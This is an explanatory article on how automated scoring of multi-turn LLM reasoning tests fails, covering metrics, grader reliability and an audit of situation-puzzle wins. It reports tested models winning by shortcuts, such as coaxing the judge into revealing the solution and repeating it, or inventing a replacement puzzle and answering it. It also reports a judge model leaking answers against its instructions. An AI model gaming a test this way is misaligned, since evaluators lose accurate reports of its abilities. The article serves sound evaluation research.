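# How automated metrics fail in multi-turn reasoning evaluations: shortcuts, rigid questioning and early stopping

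## How a multi-turn reasoning test is run and scored

A multi-turn reasoning test measures how well a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can find information it hasn't been given. In most reasoning tests, which are single-turn, the model gets a complete problem, such as a mathematics exercise, and returns one answer. In a multi-turn test, it gets an incomplete problem, asks questions over several rounds, and decides when it knows enough to answer. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using multi-turn tests. The first is that a complete problem cannot show whether a model knows how to look for missing evidence. The second is that a fixed question and its answer may have appeared in the model's training data, whereas an interactive game can hide a new answer each time.

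These tests mostly run without people. Software or another language model answers the tested model's questions, and software or another model scores the games. This makes it practical to run thousands of games, but it also means a score can go into a results table without anyone reading any of them.

### One episode from start to finish

A popular format is the situation puzzle, also called a lateral thinking puzzle or "turtle soup". A host tells a short, odd story but withholds the explanation. Players ask yes/no questions until one of them can explain the story. *Weak-eval-Strong* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned 975 of these puzzles into a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called SPLAT, and printed some of the games in full.

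In one of them, "Sweet Dreams", the player must explain why Matthew keeps reading a bedtime story to his son despite a blackout. The player and host were both language models, Llama 3 70B and WizardLM-2 respectively. Llama 3 asked whether Matthew was reading from a physical book (yes), whether a power cut had caused the blackout (yes), whether he was using a candle or some other light (no), and whether he knew the story by heart (no). In round 8 it asked whether the son was blind (no), in round 9 whether the book was in Braille or raised print (yes), and in round 10 whether Matthew was blind (yes). In round 11 it explained that Matthew reads by touch, so the blackout makes no difference to him. WizardLM-2 replied "Congratulations", and the episode ended with the puzzle solved.

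Here, Llama 3 is the *tested model*, which some papers call the player or the agent. The *answerer* replies to questions, and the *grader* awards the score. WizardLM-2 was both. An *episode* is one complete run of one task, and the *transcript* is the full record of it, with every question, reply and guess.

The three roles have different information. The tested model starts with the story and the rules, and gets further information only from the replies. The answerer has the whole explanation from the first round. The grader needs the explanation and the guess, and can award the point without reading the questions.

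### Who answers the questions

A program can reply to the tested model when a rule determines every reply. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such tasks, each with 30 problems at each of three difficulty levels, or 3,600 problems in all. Its generator creates each problem with a hidden goal and raises a size parameter to make the problem harder. The monitor checks the format of each message from the tested model, computes the reply by rule, and ends the episode on success or after 15 turns. The evaluator then computes the metrics from the finished transcript.

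In the task "Find the Impostors", the hidden answer is a row of zeros and ones, with a zero for each impostor. For six people it might be 000011. The tested model names three positions, and the monitor returns 1 if most of them are impostors and 0 otherwise. Here, positions 1, 2 and 5 return 1 because two of the three are impostors, while positions 4, 5 and 6 return 0 because only one is. When the model has settled on an answer, it submits the full row and is told whether the row is correct. Other tasks involve a password that changes by rule after every wrong try, a maze with unknown controls, and a board game against an opponent that moves at random. The monitor's replies follow fixed rules, so the model cannot get a hint by asking for one. But Li and colleagues concede that such a rigid exchange does not test reasoning in ordinary conversation.

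Situation puzzles need an answerer that understands free text, so a language model usually answers the questions and does the grading. The rules for replies vary. SPLAT allows "yes", "no" and "irrelevant". *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds "both" for questions that are partly true and partly false. In *What to Ask Next?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the answerer attaches a marker to its reply whenever a question touches on a clue that experts listed in advance.

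SPLAT's instructions also let the host give "subtle hints" after a wrong guess. WizardLM-2 did so in "Fatal Shot", a puzzle in which a hunter fires his gun and dies minutes later. Llama 3 guessed that the shot had set off a rockfall or avalanche. WizardLM-2 told it that it was on the right track and that the missing detail was the exact cause of death. Llama 3 then asked three more questions, all about the cause of death, and reached the answer, asphyxiation under the snow. This game gets the same score as "Sweet Dreams", because both count as solved in 11 rounds.

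In a third arrangement, a simulated customer answers the tested model's questions and a program does the grading. In *τ-bench* (tau-bench), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the tested model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. It gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the customer ends the conversation, the program compares the database with its correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

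One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more, but she wants to hear both sums. The agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear in its messages. This assumes that the model playing the customer does so correctly, which it sometimes doesn't. Researchers still use the airline and retail tasks, for example in *Geometry of Divergence* (2026).

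### The usual metrics

An *outcome metric* depends only on how an episode ends, while a *process metric* depends on the steps along the way. The table lists the common ones. Turns used and the invalid-move rate fall between the two because they reflect that steps happened but provide little information about their quality.

| Metric | Definition | Part of the transcript it uses | What it leaves out |
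|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Episodes whose final answer is right ÷ all episodes | The last answer | Every question and reply |
| Any-turn success | Episodes with a right guess at any turn within the limit ÷ all episodes | The verdict on each guess | The questions, and the number of wrong guesses |
| Turns used | Mean number of turns per episode | The length | What happened in the turns |
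| Invalid-move rate | Interactions with an unreadable or illegal move ÷ all interactions | The format and legality of moves | Whether the legal moves were any use |
| Question relevance | Key clues that at least one question touches ÷ all key clues | The questions, set against a list of clues | The final answer, and how many questions were wasted |
| Question divergence | 1 − average word overlap between pairs of questions | The wording of the questions | The replies, and whether the questions were to the point |

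Final accuracy and any-turn success can differ on the same game. In one puzzle that Yue and colleagues print, the player guesses wrong in round 17, asks two more questions, and guesses right in round 20. They count the puzzle as solved because a wrong guess only uses up a round. Under the rules of Fan and colleagues, where the first submission ends the episode, the player would have failed in round 17. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures by name. Yue and colleagues, for example, report any-turn success as "accuracy".

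A model that may guess repeatedly is a little better off than one given several independent tries, because it has been told which of its earlier answers were wrong, as *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks with several questions per episode, is much stricter and counts an episode only if every turn is right. Other tests give partial credit. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) broke the solution of each situation puzzle into plot points and scored the share that the model had recovered.

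Turn counts need even more care, because the average depends on how unsolved puzzles are counted. Suppose a model solves five puzzles out of ten in 7 rounds each and reaches a 15-round limit on the rest. Yue and colleagues average only the solved puzzles, which gives a score of 7. SPLAT counts each failure as 15 rounds, which gives 11. Averaging only solved puzzles can also make a model look efficient when it solves only the easy cases. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-max needed the fewest rounds (5.2) but solved just 46.2%, while Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9%. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two models only on problems that both have solved. Even then, a model may finish quickly through luck rather than good reasoning.

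The invalid-move rate matters because formatting errors can be mistaken for bad reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' games, a single unreadable message ends the episode and lowers the success rate just as a wrong answer would. However, they record four endings separately (success, failure, format error and timeout), so a reader with the full data can tell them apart.

Question relevance and question divergence come from *LatEval* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark of situation puzzles. In one puzzle, a riverboat suddenly capsizes. The solution has three key clues: a large snake dropped onto the deck, the passengers rushed to the other side, and the shift in weight overturned the boat. GPT-4 asked about overloading, a storm, a collision and a mechanical failure, and the answer was no each time. It then asked whether the passengers had suddenly moved to one side, got a yes, and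 gave its solution. Its questions touched on two of the three clues but missed the snake, so its relevance score is about 0.67.

Divergence compares the questions with one another. For questions $q_1$ to $q_n$ the formula is

$$QD = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, q_j)$$

where sim is the number of words two questions share, divided by the number of different words in both together, after removal of common words such as "the". GPT-4's storm question boils down to roughly "storm, rough, weather, caused, boat, capsize" and its collision question to "boat, capsize, collision, object, vessel". They share two words out of nine, so the overlap is 0.22 and the divergence of the pair is 0.78.

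A model can score high on divergence without asking good questions. In the English puzzles with GPT-4 as host, the small model Baichuan-chat-13B had the highest divergence, 91.4 out of 100, but its answers covered only 7.4% of the key clues. In the riverboat puzzle, it asked questions as different as how many people were aboard and whether anyone wore a life jacket.

### Reliability and validity

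A score can be unreliable, invalid or both. *Reliability* is whether another run, or another competent grader, would give about the same result. *Validity* is whether the score measures what its makers say it measures.

Reliability is the easier of the two to check. Chen and colleagues compared WizardLM-2 with human judges and found agreement on 87.5% to 100% of final verdicts, depending on difficulty, and on 84% to 90% of replies to individual questions. That sounds comfortable, but an episode contains many replies. If disagreements fell independently, a game with ten questions would have a 65% to 82% chance of containing at least one reply that a human would have given differently. (Humans also disagreed with each other, on 6% to 7% of replies.)

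Changing the grader can change scores a lot. In a task where models rebuild a web page from yes/no feedback, Yue and colleagues replaced the model that described and judged the pages, and Grok-4.1-fast's score fell from 57.22 to 31.28. The ranking of the tested models stayed broadly the same. Comparisons within one set-up may therefore be reliable even when the absolute scores are not.

The tested model can also be inconsistent. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that *all* of k runs of a task succeed, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that *at least one* does. With c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k for a task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. A task that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, about 0.54, and a pass@2 of 27/28, about 0.96. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in a single run, but its pass^8 was only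 about 25%.

None of this establishes validity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may not mean the episode was successful. An agent might break the shop's policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database in the right state. The check would reliably pass that agent. Zhou and colleagues call their scores for logic and detail "process" scores, but compute both from the summary the model writes at the end, so they reveal little about how it chose its questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the process by scoring accuracy separately from *final sufficiency*, which is whether the information gathered by the end leaves only one possible answer.

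Three validity failures are particular to tests of this kind. *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports all three in transcripts of situation puzzles. A model takes a *shortcut* when it scores high without using the ability under test, for instance by getting the answerer to reveal the solution and repeating it. It falls into a *rigid pattern* when it keeps asking the same kind of question regardless of the replies. *Premature termination* occurs when the model guesses or gives up before it has enough information to determine the answer.

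## Comparing scores with transcripts: an audit of situation puzzles

Measuring how far shortcuts inflate a score requires checking the games themselves, which Dong and colleagues did for eleven models. In 53 of the 368 games that their grader had scored as wins, the tested model had used a shortcut. It had either got the answerer to reveal the solution and repeated it, or made up a new puzzle and answered that instead. They report the counts by model, so readers can recalculate the results table without those wins.

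### The experiment

Public collections of situation puzzles vary in quality, and some have copyright or translation problems, so Dong and colleagues licensed theirs from a company that specialises in such games. They reviewed the puzzles by hand, adding some and cutting others, and ended up with 176. The puzzles are short, averaging 68 characters for the story and 150 for the solution. All eleven models got the same prompts and at most 50 rounds per puzzle, compared with 15 or 20 in the tests described above.

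GPT-4o answered the questions and graded the guesses. It was instructed to reply to each question with "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown" and not to give specific information about the solution. GPT-4o was also one of the eleven tested models, so it graded itself in the games it played.

### Asking for the answer, or changing the question

In one of the printed games, the tested model has to work out why a grandmother won't let the narrator eat apples of a certain colour. The model writes that it has done its best, gives up and asks for the real reason. GPT-4o replies that the model has not guessed correctly, then gives the full explanation. The grandmother had planted poisonous apples to protect the narrator. Yellow ones poisoned the family, green ones the classmates and red ones the villagers. The tested model submits this explanation as its guess, and GPT-4o congratulates it.

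This is *answer leakage*, in which the answerer reveals something the tested model was supposed to work out or ask for. It was a problem here because the game continued after the model gave up, so the model could repeat the answer it had just read. The request itself was ordinary, since people who give up on a puzzle usually want to hear the solution too. Dong and colleagues allow that a model may draw out the answer without intending to.

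In the other printed game, the tested model suddenly proposes another game and supplies both a new question and its answer. GPT-4o tells it to start. The model then gives the answer it just wrote, and GPT-4o congratulates it on guessing correctly. Dong and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed the swap because the new puzzle closely resembled the old one.

Both games are *invalid successes*, episodes that count as successes although the test was not meant to reward how they were reached. They need different checks because after a leak, the final guess matches the stored solution and only the route to it is wrong, whereas after a swap, the "correct" verdict itself is false. Re-grading the final guesses against the stored solutions would therefore catch the swaps but miss every leak. In this experiment, it would have found at most 17 of the 53 invalid successes.

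### The results without the shortcut wins

The last column below subtracts both kinds of shortcut from the wins.

| Tested model | Wins out of 176 | Repeated a leaked answer | Swapped the puzzle | Wins left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 5 | 1 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Qwen-Max | 46 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
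| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| QwQ-Plus | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

DeepSeek-R1 keeps first place, but its lead over GPT-4o shrinks from seven puzzles to one. Even the seven-puzzle lead was smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about nine puzzles if the two models each solve about a third of the 176 puzzles and their results are independent.

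The changes are bigger lower in the ranking. Llama-3.1-70B goes from two wins ahead of DeepSeek-V3 to seven behind. Llama-3.1-8B loses 15 of its 21 wins and drops from joint seventh place to last. It also accounts for 12 of the 17 puzzle swaps. Repeating a leaked answer was more widespread, and eight of the eleven models won at least three games that way.

Shortcuts account for 14% of wins across all eleven models, but the share for individual models ranges from 0% to 71%. Reducing other people's results by a fixed percentage to account for shortcuts would therefore be wrong for nearly every model.

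The subtraction assumes that the model would have lost every game it won by a shortcut. That may be too harsh, because a model that was refused the solution might have gone on to solve the puzzle. If it would have won all of those games anyway, the original table stands. A middle assumption is that it would have won them at the same rate as its other games. Llama-3.1-70B won 30 of its other 167 games, or 18%, which would give it 1.6 of the nine disputed games and a total of about 32. It would have needed eight of the nine to finish ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to believe because it had mostly asked for the solution in those games. The same method gives DeepSeek-R1 a total of 58.

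Dong and colleagues counted shortcuts only among games scored as wins, so a zero in the table means that no shortcut led to a win. The model may still have asked for the answer and been refused. Some of the zeros are also based on few wins. If 14% of QwQ-Plus's wins on puzzles like these were shortcuts, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 wins. For GPT-4o, which had 55 wins, a shortcut rate of about 5% would give the same chance.

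Dong and colleagues also don't say who classified the wins, or whether a second person checked. This hardly matters for games as blatant as the two they print, but it matters more for hints like the one the host gave in "Fatal Shot", where two careful readers could disagree about whether the win that followed was valid.

The count also leaves out the other two failures, rigid patterns and surrender. Dong and colleagues give one example of the first, a model that asked 14 questions in a row about who had taken a daughter away, and a few typical phrases for the second, but no rate for either. They also suspect that DeepSeek had seen some of the puzzles in training. If so, DeepSeek-R1's remaining 56 wins may still be too many. The latest dated model in the table is a Qwen-Max version from April 2025, so the percentages don't show how often current models take these shortcuts. The loopholes exist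 regardless of the tested model's age, wherever the answerer knows the solution and its replies are unrestricted.

### Why the grader's reliability gave no warning

By the usual standard, GPT-4o performed well. Dong and colleagues compared a random sample of 500 of its replies to questions with those of human annotators, and the two agreed on 462 (92.4%). The researchers judged 11 of the other 38 replies to be acceptable as well.

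For the guesses, four annotators marked 183 of them as right or wrong, and Dong and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that a group of graders would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the average share of grader pairs that agree on an item, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if graders assigned verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.6908 among the four human annotators and 0.6918 with GPT-4o added as a fifth grader, so by this measure GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

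(The humans were not all that consistent with one another. If half of the guesses were right, a kappa of 0.69 means that two annotators disagreed on about 15% of them.)

None of this would have exposed the leaks. A guess that repeats a leaked solution is correct, so GPT-4o and the annotators agree on it, and the shortcut can only raise the measured agreement. The sample of replies was also unlikely to reveal the leaks, because few replies contain one. If the games averaged 20 rounds, eleven models playing 176 puzzles would have received about 38,700 replies, and only 36 wins depended on a leak. Assuming one leaking reply for each of those wins, a random sample of 500 replies has a 37% chance of including at least one. That reply would then be counted among the 38 disagreements and look like an ordinary mistake.

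A check on swapped puzzles is more likely to catch the error, because an annotator with the original solution would mark the guess as wrong. But there were only 17 swaps, compared with at least 368 guesses (one for every win) and probably far more.

Dong and colleagues say that two existing process metrics, question relevance and question divergence, also miss the shortcuts, but they don't test this by computing either metric on their own games. They are surely right about divergence. If a model asks 20 ordinary questions and then asks for the solution, only 20 of the 210 pairs of questions include that request, so it can shift the average by a tenth at most. Relevance could be more useful than they suggest. If a model asks about none of the key clues and then states the whole solution, it will have a low relevance score and a correct answer, which is a good reason to read the transcript.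 A lucky guess or a memorised puzzle would produce the same result, so the scores alone can't show whether the model asked for the solution.

As with the host in SPLAT, small error rates also add up in the honest games. Leaving out the 11 acceptable disagreements, 27 of the 500 replies were wrong, or 5.4%. A game that runs to 50 rounds will then contain 2.7 wrong replies on average. If errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is

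$$(1 - 0.054)^{50} \approx 0.06$$

or 6%. For a 20-round game it is 33%. Real errors probably cluster in confusing puzzles. That would leave the average unchanged but spread the errors less evenly, with more clean games than the formula gives and some very bad ones.

The damage a wrong reply does depends on the question. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had one model identify an everyday object by questioning another. They report that a wrong reply could make little difference or derail the whole game. They found no simple remedy, because the mistakes came from gaps in the answering model's knowledge of the object.

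A simulation in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) gives some idea of how many of these errors a reader could find. It used Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which a player guesses a secret five-digit number and the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. The simulated hosts had no stored number and had to keep each reply compatible with the earlier ones. A host that managed this on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and at 90%, it did so in 24%. Games with an honest host lasted about six guesses. At a 5% slip rate, roughly a quarter of six-turn games contain a slip, so in more than half of those games the slip happened to fit the host's earlier replies and left no visible contradiction. An answerer in a situation puzzle has the solution in front of it, so these percentages don't carry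 over, but a search for contradictions in its replies would likewise miss some of the errors.

Reply errors and shortcuts also bias the results in the same direction. A wrong "no" hurts a model that builds its explanation from the replies, but not one that asks for the solution outright.

### Whether the judge or the framework failed

Dong and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are "not inherent flaws of LLMs as judges" and blame the design of the evaluation. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the judge, GPT-4o, was also at fault for not following its instructions. It was explicitly told not to reveal specific information, but in 36 of the games scored as wins it gave away the answer when a player coaxed it. It also replied "Please start the game" to the model that swapped puzzles, which was not one of the four permitted replies.

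The agreement study doesn't show that GPT-4o withholds the solution when a player gives up and requests it, because the study compared GPT-4o with humans only on ordinary questions and guesses. One could test this by sending GPT-4o the same request many times and counting the refusals. The leak counts in the results table can't replace this test, because they depend on both how often the tested model requested the solution and how often GPT-4o revealed it. DeepSeek-V3's count of zero could mean that it never requested the solution or that GPT-4o refused every time.

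There is still a good case against the framework. A few lines of code between the two models could have discarded every reply except the four permitted ones, whatever GPT-4o wrote. If admitting defeat had ended the game, the model in the apple puzzle could not have used what it had read. A separate grader given only the stored solution and the final guess would not have received the invented puzzle.

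Kocakir and Ugurdag propose the strictest version of this approach, in which a program draws the secret number, stores it and computes every reply, and the language model only passes the replies on. The model can't look up the number until the game ends, so no player can persuade it to reveal the number early. The paper also considers an easier version that puts the secret in a hidden message to the model, but warns that the model can reveal it when asked. Situation puzzles essentially work this way. These puzzles can't use the strictest version because no simple program can decide whether, say, the grandmother disliked the villagers. A language model has to read the question, but it doesn't need to be free to write a paragraph in reply.

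GPT-4o failed as an answerer, and the framework awarded points as a result. Someone who runs a test is better off changing the framework first, because a filter on the replies works however the answerer behaves. Dong and colleagues think that better prompts might reduce the shortcuts, but their preliminary trials gave no conclusive evidence that prompts could eliminate them.

### Whether newer tests check for these shortcuts

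Two tests from 2026 have stricter rules than Dong and colleagues used, but neither includes a count of wins that came from a leaked answer or a swapped puzzle.

Yue and colleagues limit the answerer to four replies, explicitly to avoid leaking too much, and limit the verdict on a final attempt to "correct" or "incorrect". If the software enforces those limits, an answerer cannot explain the solution as GPT-4o did. Yue and colleagues do not say whether the software does this, and they report no human check of the replies. All six of their models score 0% when they must answer without asking questions. This is useful evidence against memorised solutions, but the test cannot detect leaks, which can only happen in a conversation.

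With 46 puzzles, even a few invalid successes would matter. The best model, Gemini-3-flash, solved 14 (30.4%) and Qwen3-max solved two (4.3%), so someone could read all the winning games in an afternoon.

Cheng, Yang and Xu (2026) use a different game in *Query Your Way Out*. In their Active Probing Benchmark, the tested model has 15 rounds to identify a hidden concept by asking four-option multiple-choice questions. The concept is one of 960 specialised concepts taken from Wikipedia, such as a rare disease. DeepSeek V3 both answers the questions and grades the model, with the Wikipedia article in its prompt. The prompt requires it to mark each option as correct or incorrect in a fixed format, and forbids it to include the concept's name or anything from the article in that part of the reply.

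Reply lengths give some indirect evidence that DeepSeek V3 kept to the format. Its replies averaged 460 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, and puzzles averaged about 14 rounds, so it used about 33 tokens a round. The format itself takes up roughly that many, so long explanations must have been rare. Short leaks are still possible, because the name of a disease may add only a few tokens.

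Swapping the puzzle should be harder here, because the concept stays in DeepSeek V3's prompt throughout and the tested model must name it to win, either in its message or as one of the four options. But DeepSeek V3 still decides whether the concept has been named, and Cheng and colleagues found that it sometimes accepted a closely related attribute as the concept itself. They give no count of these false wins. The rule on options also lets a model that has narrowed down the possibilities list four candidates in one question and win if any of them is right, which gives it up to four guesses in each of its last few rounds.

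To check whether the choice of grader drove their results, Cheng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3 with Claude Sonnet 4 for seven of the tested models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, which for seven models means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. This suggests that the ranking depends little on the grader, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on both graders would not lower the correlation. The correlation can also stay high when a model's score changes a lot. In the table above, the rankings before and after the subtraction have a correlation of 0.91, even though one model lost 71% of its wins.

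Two tests from 2025 did include a safeguard against one shortcut each. In Hutson and colleagues' object game, a third model checks every question before the answerer sees it and sends back "What is the object?" and similar questions. They tested this checker on 1,000 questions and found it 95% accurate, but only at sorting questions into types such as attribute or location. It is unknown how many requests for the answer got through. This matters most when the tested model may ask only open questions and make direct guesses, because the answerer then replies in free text. In that condition the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 39.4% to 97.4%. Better questions may well explain the rise, as Hutson and colleagues argue. But the prompt they print for this condition omits the sentence that forbids asking what the object is, and the answerer's prompt has no instruction to withhold the object's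 name.

The situation puzzles in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) run for 25 rounds, and the tested model writes its explanation only after the conversation ends. A formula then compares the explanation with the stored solution character by character, so there is no grader for the model to mislead with a new puzzle. However, the score is crude. In its usual form, a character-level comparison counts the characters that two texts share and ignores their order, so a scrambled copy of the solution would get full marks, while a correct explanation in other words would lose some. The formula also doesn't account for where an explanation came from. If the answerer accidentally reveals the solution in round 10, the tested model can copy it at the end and score perfectly.

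## Checking whether the answerer gives information away

A simulated customer can leak information in one ordinary sentence, which is harder to spot in a transcript than the puzzle judge giving away whole solutions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) gives an example of a simulated user doing part of the tested model's work. In a mobile-phone support task, the model was supposed to find out who was calling, but the customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The model went on to solve the task and got the same score it would have got by asking for these details.

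A simulated user can also help the model by conceding too easily or ending the conversation early. Suppose a customer is instructed to argue for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, so the database should stay unchanged. If the customer gives up after the first refusal, the model gets the point without having to keep refusing. More often these two faults hurt the model, because if a customer leaves after making only two of three requests, the database ends up in the wrong state.

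### One tested model, seven simulated users

Jain and Sandhu measured how often simulated users break their own rules by keeping GPT-5.5 as the tested model and changing only the model that played the customer. They used seven customer models on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in phone support, 114 in retail, 97 in banking and 50 for an airline. Each simulated user played each task once, which gave 2,625 episodes, and they could score 2,618 of them.

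Every task has private instructions that tell the customer who they are, what they know and what they want. There are also general guidelines, one of which is to "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." Claude Opus 4.8 turned these texts into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria per task, each backed by a word-for-word quotation, and GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed them. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the episodes without knowing which model had played the customer. For an episode $i$ with $m$ criteria, the fidelity $f_i$ and the overall User Fidelity Score (UFS) are

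$$f_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\ \text{passes}\}, \qquad \mathrm{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\ \text{passes}\}$ is 1 if criterion $j$ passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the episode's score 0. The UFS is therefore the share of the $N$ episodes in which the user broke no rule, regardless of whether the tested model succeeded.

| Simulated user | Mean reward of GPT-5.5 | Fidelity of the user | Reward, phone support only | Fidelity, phone support only |
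|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 |

GPT-5.5's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. With one run per task, chance alone would typically spread the scores by at most about six points across seven equally good user models, so most of this 15-point range probably reflects real differences between them. In retail, the range was almost 30 points, which could easily reorder a leaderboard if two teams used different user models.

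The user broke at least one rule in 24.4% of the successful episodes, but the rate varied widely by domain. The published domain figures imply a rate of about 43% for phone support and about 13% for the other three domains combined. They also imply that users broke a rule in about 27% of all episodes, so violations were only slightly less common in the successful ones.

The most common fault was early disclosure, with 480 cases, compared with 134 in which the user strayed from its goal. Jain and Sandhu compared the pass rate with and without each fault, separately for each combination of user and domain. Straying from the goal lowered the pass rate by 0.515 on average. Early disclosure changed it by only −0.043 on average, and the median change was slightly positive. Someone monitoring the reward would therefore soon notice a user straying from its goal, but not one disclosing information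 too early. In phone support, GPT-5.5 received exactly the same reward with Sonnet 4.6 as the user as it did with GPT-4.1-mini, although Sonnet 4.6 broke a rule in more than half of its episodes and GPT-4.1-mini in about a quarter.

Early disclosure can matter even if it barely changes the pass rate, because these tests are partly about gathering information and it leaves less to gather. Among successful episodes, GPT-5.5 made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too early. Jain and Sandhu found this with all seven users, but they don't report a comparison matched by task, so part of the gap could come from users disclosing early on tasks that need fewer steps anyway. Across the seven users, average conversation length correlated closely with fidelity (0.955) and much less with reward (0.594). A process metric such as the number of questions asked can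 thus change with the user model even if the tested model and its reward stay the same.

The small effect on the pass rate may also be particular to GPT-5.5, the only model the experiment tested. A strong model would probably have asked John Smith for his name and number anyway. A weaker model that tends to skip this step would benefit more from a customer who volunteers them.

The evaluation is also limited because the same model wrote the criteria and graded the episodes, and the human audit consisted of one author reading ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments. In phone support, the simulated user has its own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, so a program can check without a judge whether it did what it was supposed to do. Users skipped a required action in 54 of 658 episodes, and in 23 of those they still passed every criterion. In one successful episode, Gemma-26B wrote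 that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the switch. Counting the skipped actions would lower the phone-support fidelity scores by 0.01 to 0.07 without changing the ranking.

### Illusory successes

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call it an illusory success when the tested model succeeds although the simulated user broke a rule. Their measure is the share of such cases among all successes:

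$$\frac{FP}{TP + FP}$$

where FP is the number of successes with a faulty user and TP the number with a faultless one. (They call this the false positive rate, a name that usually refers to the share of actual negatives that a test wrongly marks as positive.) With five ordinary ways of prompting a simulated user, the share was between 48.1% and 60.6%. With their own simulator, ARGUS, it was 33.6%.

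ARGUS keeps the customer's outstanding items in a list outside the language model's text. After each message from the tested model, a first step adds, removes or changes an item, or waits. A second step then writes the customer's reply from the list. This is meant to stop the customer from forgetting a request or skipping a condition.

In one example, a customer booking a hotel is supposed to ask first for a guesthouse in the centre, then accept any accommodation there, then ask for the expensive places, and finally choose the cheapest of those. The tested model found no guesthouse and offered two hotels, at £147 and £237, both in the expensive category. The customer took the cheaper one, so the booking was correct even though the model never had to deal with the request for expensive places.

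This is a strict standard. The same two hotels would have remained options if the customer had stated the preference, and many real customers wouldn't have mentioned it either. The measure still gives this episode the same weight as one in which the customer reveals the answer.

The difference between the 48.1% to 60.6% and the 24.4% from UserProxyBench doesn't show that one group had worse simulated users. ARGUS applies the same twelve criteria to every conversation, and some of them concern format, such as whether the user wrote the exact marker that ends the episode. UserProxyBench has 5.7 criteria per task on average, all taken from the user's instructions. Both count an episode as faulty if the user fails a single criterion, so more criteria mean more faulty episodes. A user with an independent 5% chance of failing each criterion would fail at least one of six in 26% of episodes and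 at least one of twelve in 46%. The tested model, the user models, the judge and some of the tasks also differed.

The comparison between ARGUS and the other simulators is sounder because all of them were judged by the same criteria. Some of ARGUS's improvement is still in formatting. On the retail tasks, it got the end marker wrong in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 11% to 14% for the ordinary simulators. The gap was larger for violated constraints, which include leaking information early and accepting an option the instructions rule out. ARGUS violated constraints in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39% to 47% for the ordinary simulators.

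A simulated user that follows its instructions more closely can raise or lower the tested model's score. With the largest Qwen model playing the customer, ARGUS raised task success from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in the airline tasks, compared with the standard simulator. Presumably such a user stops giving undeserved help and causing undeserved confusion, and the task determines which change has the larger effect.

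### An audit that found almost no errors

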